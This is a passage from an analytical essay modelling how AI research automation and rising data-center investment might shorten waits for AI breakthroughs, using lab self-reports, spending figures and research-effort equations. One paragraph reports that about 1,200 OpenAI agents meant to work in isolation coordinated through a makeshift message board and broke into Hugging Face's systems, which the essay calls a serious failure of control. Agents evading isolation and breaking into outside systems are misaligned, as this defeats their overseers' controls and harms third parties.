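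Chan and colleagues cite more favorable evidence. An automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. In some situations, AI systems have also predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. Better predictions could matter a great deal even if AI systems had no original ideas, because they would help a laboratory with 50 promising ideas choose which five to test. But such a system learns from past research, so its predictions may be least reliable for an idea unlike anything in that research.

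### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI published several measures of automated research in 2026. All the figures in the table are self-reported.

| Measure | What the company reports | Why it does not give a number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI (Anthropic) | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
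| Code merged per engineer per day (Anthropic) | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More lines do not mean proportionally more progress |
| Decisions about research (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025 | A good decision is only one step in a project |
| Share of research and development that Claude leads (Anthropic) | About 1% in early 2026, 26% in August | People still supervise the work |
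| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | In place by September 2026 | People still choose the research priorities |

To calculate the 26%, Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company says it used its own models for the ratings. It has published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the categories or see whether choosing research directions is among the automated work.

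If AI could do only 26% of the tasks in Tadepalli's model, even unlimited copies would multiply research capacity by only about 2.2. At 80%, the limit would be about 62. The 26% could therefore matter more as a sign of how quickly the share is rising than as a measure of what AI contributes now. These limits leave out the help people get from AI on the remaining tasks.

OpenAI, which announced its research intern milestone in *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can save a researcher a lot of work, but a thousand of them would need many people to direct them.

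METR reports that only four of 18 people surveyed at Anthropic in the spring thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer system, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, though they may need hours or days.

### Many copies of the same researcher

Copies of one AI system tend toward the same ideas, as Trammell warned. In their first study, Si and his colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. The model repeated itself more often as it went on.

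Copies may also make the same mistakes when they judge ideas. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they are copies that always agree, all three miss it 20% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c, averaging the judgments of n copies is as accurate as averaging this many independent judgments:

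n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent judges, and a million copies are still worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten. A laboratory would gain more by making its AI researchers less alike than by running more of them, for example by using models from different developers or training some copies on different problems. Even models from different developers might share many errors if they were built with similar data and methods.

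Copies work fast and share knowledge, and a company can also upgrade them all at once by improving the system, whereas human researchers have to learn each new skill individually. Copies may also be able to coordinate in large numbers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This serious failure of control showed that large groups of agents can organize themselves, but not that they can do original research together. Trammell's limit on parallel work would also apply to them.

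Shared errors matter more when ideas take longer to test. A thousand copies of an AI system that all favor the same bad change to NanoGPT can discover the mistake with a training run of less than two minutes. But if they all favor the same bad design for a model that takes three months to train, the laboratory loses three months, however quickly they thought of it.

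## How much time growing investment can save

More money for AI research can bring forward improvements that would have come anyway and shorten the wait for new ideas. The time saved depends on how long investment keeps growing and how much of the money reaches people looking for new ideas.

### How fast investment is growing

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centers, chips and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, with $220 billion from Amazon, about $200 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and about $140 billion from Meta. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has since risen by about 70% a year.

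The stock of AI chips, measured in computing power, has grown faster than that, by about 3.3-fold a year. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and AI has probably taken a growing share of the spending.

Much of this equipment serves customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose 3.8-fold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Those costs include running Claude for paying users as well as research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, reconstructs OpenAI's research computing from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and finds roughly exponential growth.

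No laboratory has published what share of its research is aimed at finding new ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that half of all computing power goes to research on capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody outside the laboratories knows what their experiments are. Most of a laboratory's experiments might be adjustments to the training data for its next model, and only a few might test unfamiliar designs. If half of its computing power went to research and 5% of that research tested unfamiliar ideas, only $2.50 of every $100 it spent on computing would go toward finding a conceptual advance.

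### What could stop the growth

The largest companies can no longer pay for all of this out of current income. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their operations and investments. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. The four big spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting these results. Google's parent company, Alphabet, borrowed $28.7 billion during the quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*.

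Bank of America expects the big data center companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be about 60% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, so even this high estimate implies slower growth than the past year's 84%.

Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, has grown even faster than its computing costs, and the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Anthropic can meet them only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may sharply reduce their spending if it fails to generate revenue, and progress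 would then depend more on better algorithms.

The size of the economy sets a more distant limit. The United States produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would exceed that total in about six years. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that productivity will not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research, citing *Running out of GDP*, a forthcoming paper by the economist Basil Halperin. AI could raise this limit by making the economy grow faster, but some of that growth would have to happen before investors could spend it.

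Construction takes time too. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to increase spending in steps and check the results of each step before committing to the next. If each step multiplies computing power by ten and takes one year, computing power grows tenfold a year. If each step takes two years, yearly growth falls to 3.2-fold. Larger projects tend to take longer, so growth can slow even while investors remain enthusiastic.

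Power and local politics add to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The canceled projects were worth $85 billion over three years, which is small compared with the $720 billion or more that four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Microsoft also lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity.

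Trained people may be the hardest input to increase. A laboratory with 4,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would have 324,000 after four years. Stanford HAI counted about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. For research effort to keep tripling every year for several more years, the growth would therefore have to come mostly from computing power and from AI systems that do some of the research.

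### A one-off increase in effort

Suppose research effort (S) triples every year, and the duplication exponent (λ) and the difficulty exponent (β) are both 0.5. The technology (A) then also triples every year. Now suppose investors suddenly fund ten times as much research effort, which keeps tripling every year from this higher level.

The Jones equation becomes easy to solve when it describes the square root of A. With both exponents at 0.5, it reduces to:

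yearly increase in √A = ½ × θ × √S

The increase depends only on current effort. If A starts at 1, then √A rises from 1 to √3, or 1.73, in the first year of the old trend, a gain of 0.73. Ten times the effort makes this gain √10, or 3.16, times as large. After t years:

√A = 1 + 3.16 × (3^(t/2) − 1)

After one year, √A is 3.32 and A is about 11. On the old trend, A would have taken ln 11 / ln 3, or 2.2 years, to reach that level.

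| Time since the increase | Progress, in years of the old trend | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 7.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 years | 12.1 years | 2.1 years |

The lead stops growing at about 2.1 years. After a long time, the 1s in the formula no longer matter, and √A is 3.16 times what it would have been. A is then ten times what it would have been, and on the old trend the technology takes this long to improve tenfold:

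final lead = ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years

Effort would have taken the same amount of time to rise tenfold without the extra money. The final lead is the same for any λ and β above zero, as long as the field was growing steadily beforehand. The duplication exponent, λ, only changes how soon the lead arrives. The first year brings 2.8 years of progress if λ is 1, and 1.6 years if λ is 0.25.

Extra money saves less time in a field that is already expanding quickly. If effort had been doubling every year instead of tripling, a tenfold increase would save 3.3 years. In a field where effort grew by only 5% a year, the same increase would eventually save 47 years.

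A permanently faster pace requires effort to grow faster. If the return to research effort (r) is 1, doubling the pace means raising effort ninefold every year instead of threefold. The field would make 1.3 years of normal progress in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 1.9 in the third, approaching two years of progress per year. After three years, it would have about the same lead as the field with the one-off increase. It would be using 729 times its original effort, compared with 270 times in the other field, but its lead would keep growing.

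Conversely, progress slows when effort stops growing. If effort triples every year for four years and then stays flat, the technology improves 81-fold in the first four years, but the next 81-fold improvement takes 14.6 years.

### Four years of growth and one missing breakthrough

A conceptual advance with the 2% yearly hazard rate from the earlier example has a median wait of 34.7 years if effort stays constant. Suppose instead that effort triples every year for four years, reaching 81 times its present level, and then stays flat.

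The median wait ends when the cumulative hazard reaches ln 2, or 0.69. If λ is 0.5, the waiting-time formula for growing effort gives a cumulative hazard after four years of:

0.02 × (9 − 1) / (0.5 × ln 3) = 0.29

The hazard is then nine times its original level, or 18% a year. The remaining 0.40 takes another 2.2 years, so the median wait is 6.2 years. The table also adds two years for testing the idea, which extra effort does not shorten.

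| λ | Median wait | Chance of the breakthrough within ten years | Median wait plus testing | Time saved, without and with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 years | almost 100% | 5.3 years | 90%, 85% |
| 0.5 | 6.2 years | 75% | 8.2 years | 82%, 78% |
| 0.25 | 13.1 years | 40% | 15.1 years | 62%, 59% |
| 0 | 34.7 years | 18% | 36.7 years | 0%, 0% |

Testing makes the years saved a smaller share of the total wait, though their number stays the same. This reduction is larger when a breakthrough is already close. With a starting hazard of 20% and λ at 1, growing effort cuts the median wait from 3.5 years to 1.4, a saving of 59%. Adding two years of testing lowers the saving to 37%.

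A slower expansion still provides most of the benefit. Suppose spending grows by 60% a year, as in the Bank of America estimate, and each dollar buys 40% more research every year because chips improve. Effort then grows about 2.2-fold a year. If this continues for four years and effort then stays constant, the median waits are 4.2 years at λ = 1, 8.9 years at λ = 0.5 and 16.7 years at λ = 0.25.

A crash after the boom would also do limited damage, because researchers would still have far more resources than today. If effort tripled every year for four years and then fell by half, it would still be about 40 times today's level, and the median wait at λ = 0.5 would be 7.2 years, compared with 6.2 without the crash.

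### The share that looks for new ideas

These waits assume that the search for new ideas grows as fast as the whole budget. If a constant 5% of effort goes to that search and the resulting hazard today is 2%, the waits stay the same, because tripling the budget also triples the search.

The share of effort spent searching matters if the 2% starting hazard is for a field in which everyone is searching. If only 5% of effort goes to the search, the starting hazard falls to 0.1% at λ = 1, or about 0.45% at λ = 0.5. Growth in the budget still saves a great deal of time, but the breakthrough comes much later than it would if everyone were searching.

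The share of effort devoted to new ideas could also fall as budgets grow, for example if a laboratory spends each new investment on enlarging its existing program. Suppose the share halves every year for four years, then stays constant, while total effort triples every year. Over those four years, the effort devoted to new ideas grows only 1.5-fold a year, or about fivefold in total, while total effort grows 81-fold.

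| λ | Median wait with a constant share and a 2% hazard today | Median wait if the share halves each year | Median wait if 2% required everyone to search but only 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 years | 8.9 years | 11.7 years |
| 0.5 | 6.2 years | 16.7 years | 19.6 years |
| 0.25 | 13.1 years | 23.8 years | 26.0 years |
| 0 | 34.7 years | 34.7 years | 34.7 years |

If the share fell to a third of its previous level every year, the search would not grow. The median wait would be 34.7 years whatever the value of λ, and the extra money would not bring the breakthrough any sooner.

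### Which inputs rest on evidence

Only the past growth of effort comes from data, and even that is a rough estimate.

| Input | Value used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effort so far | Threefold a year | Estimates that AI computing power grows 3.3-fold and laboratory staff two- to threefold |
| Future growth of effort | Threefold a year for four years, then none | Assumption, probably optimistic about finance and staff |
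| λ | 0 to 1 | Assumption, because nobody has measured it reliably in AI |
| β | 0.5 | Assumption, with no effect on the final lead in years or on the wait for the breakthrough |
| Starting hazard | 2% a year | Invented for illustration |
| Testing time | 2 years | Assumption |
| Share of effort seeking new ideas | Constant, 5% or halving every year | Assumption, because laboratories publish no figures |

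If λ equals β, then r is 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use. In a note for METR, two of them describe their calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". *Agreements Have a Clock* also uses an exponent of one half for the response to research computing, but as an assumption. It supposes that computing power quadruples every year, so research capacity doubles annually.

### What the four views imply

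If ideas get harder to find, as Charles Jones and his co-authors expect, a large one-off investment gives AI about two extra years of ordinary progress, but far more years could be lost if effort stopped growing. With λ and β both at 1, the 81-fold improvement that took four years with growing effort would take 73 years with constant effort. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a model with a similar implication, in which slower growth in computing power slows AI progress in proportion.

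Eth and Davidson would question the assumption that effort levels off after four years. If investment produced AI systems that could do research, effort might keep rising without more money. If such systems raised effort another tenfold at the end of the fourth year, the median wait for the breakthrough would fall from 6.2 years to 4.7 at λ = 0.5, and from 13.1 to 9.1 at λ = 0.25. With r above 1 and no other bottleneck, the lead in ordinary progress could also keep growing instead of stopping at 2.1 years. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts in a 2025 pilot study gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

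If experiments set the limit, the time saved depends on what the money buys. If a laboratory triples its staff for four years but gets no more chips, and researchers are poor substitutes for computing power (an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights), research effort can never double. The median wait at λ = 1 is then about 18 years instead of 3.3. If computing power grows along with staff, the shorter wait is possible again, but the two years of testing remain. This outcome is more likely under current investment because so much of it goes to chips, at least while companies can finance and power them.

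Sutskever and LeCun believe that the industry puts too much of its effort into one approach. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, goes further, arguing that the strategy must fail despite a planned $5 trillion of data center investment between 2026 and 2030. If they are right about where the money goes, the columns with a small or falling share describe the industry better than the one with a constant share and a 2% hazard. Redirecting research could then save years at little cost. When only 5% of effort goes toward new ideas, raising this to 10% cuts the median wait from 11.7 years to 7.4 if λ is 1, and from 19.6 to 14.6 if λ is 0.5. Doubling the entire research budget while leaving the share at 5% would shorten the wait by the same amount.
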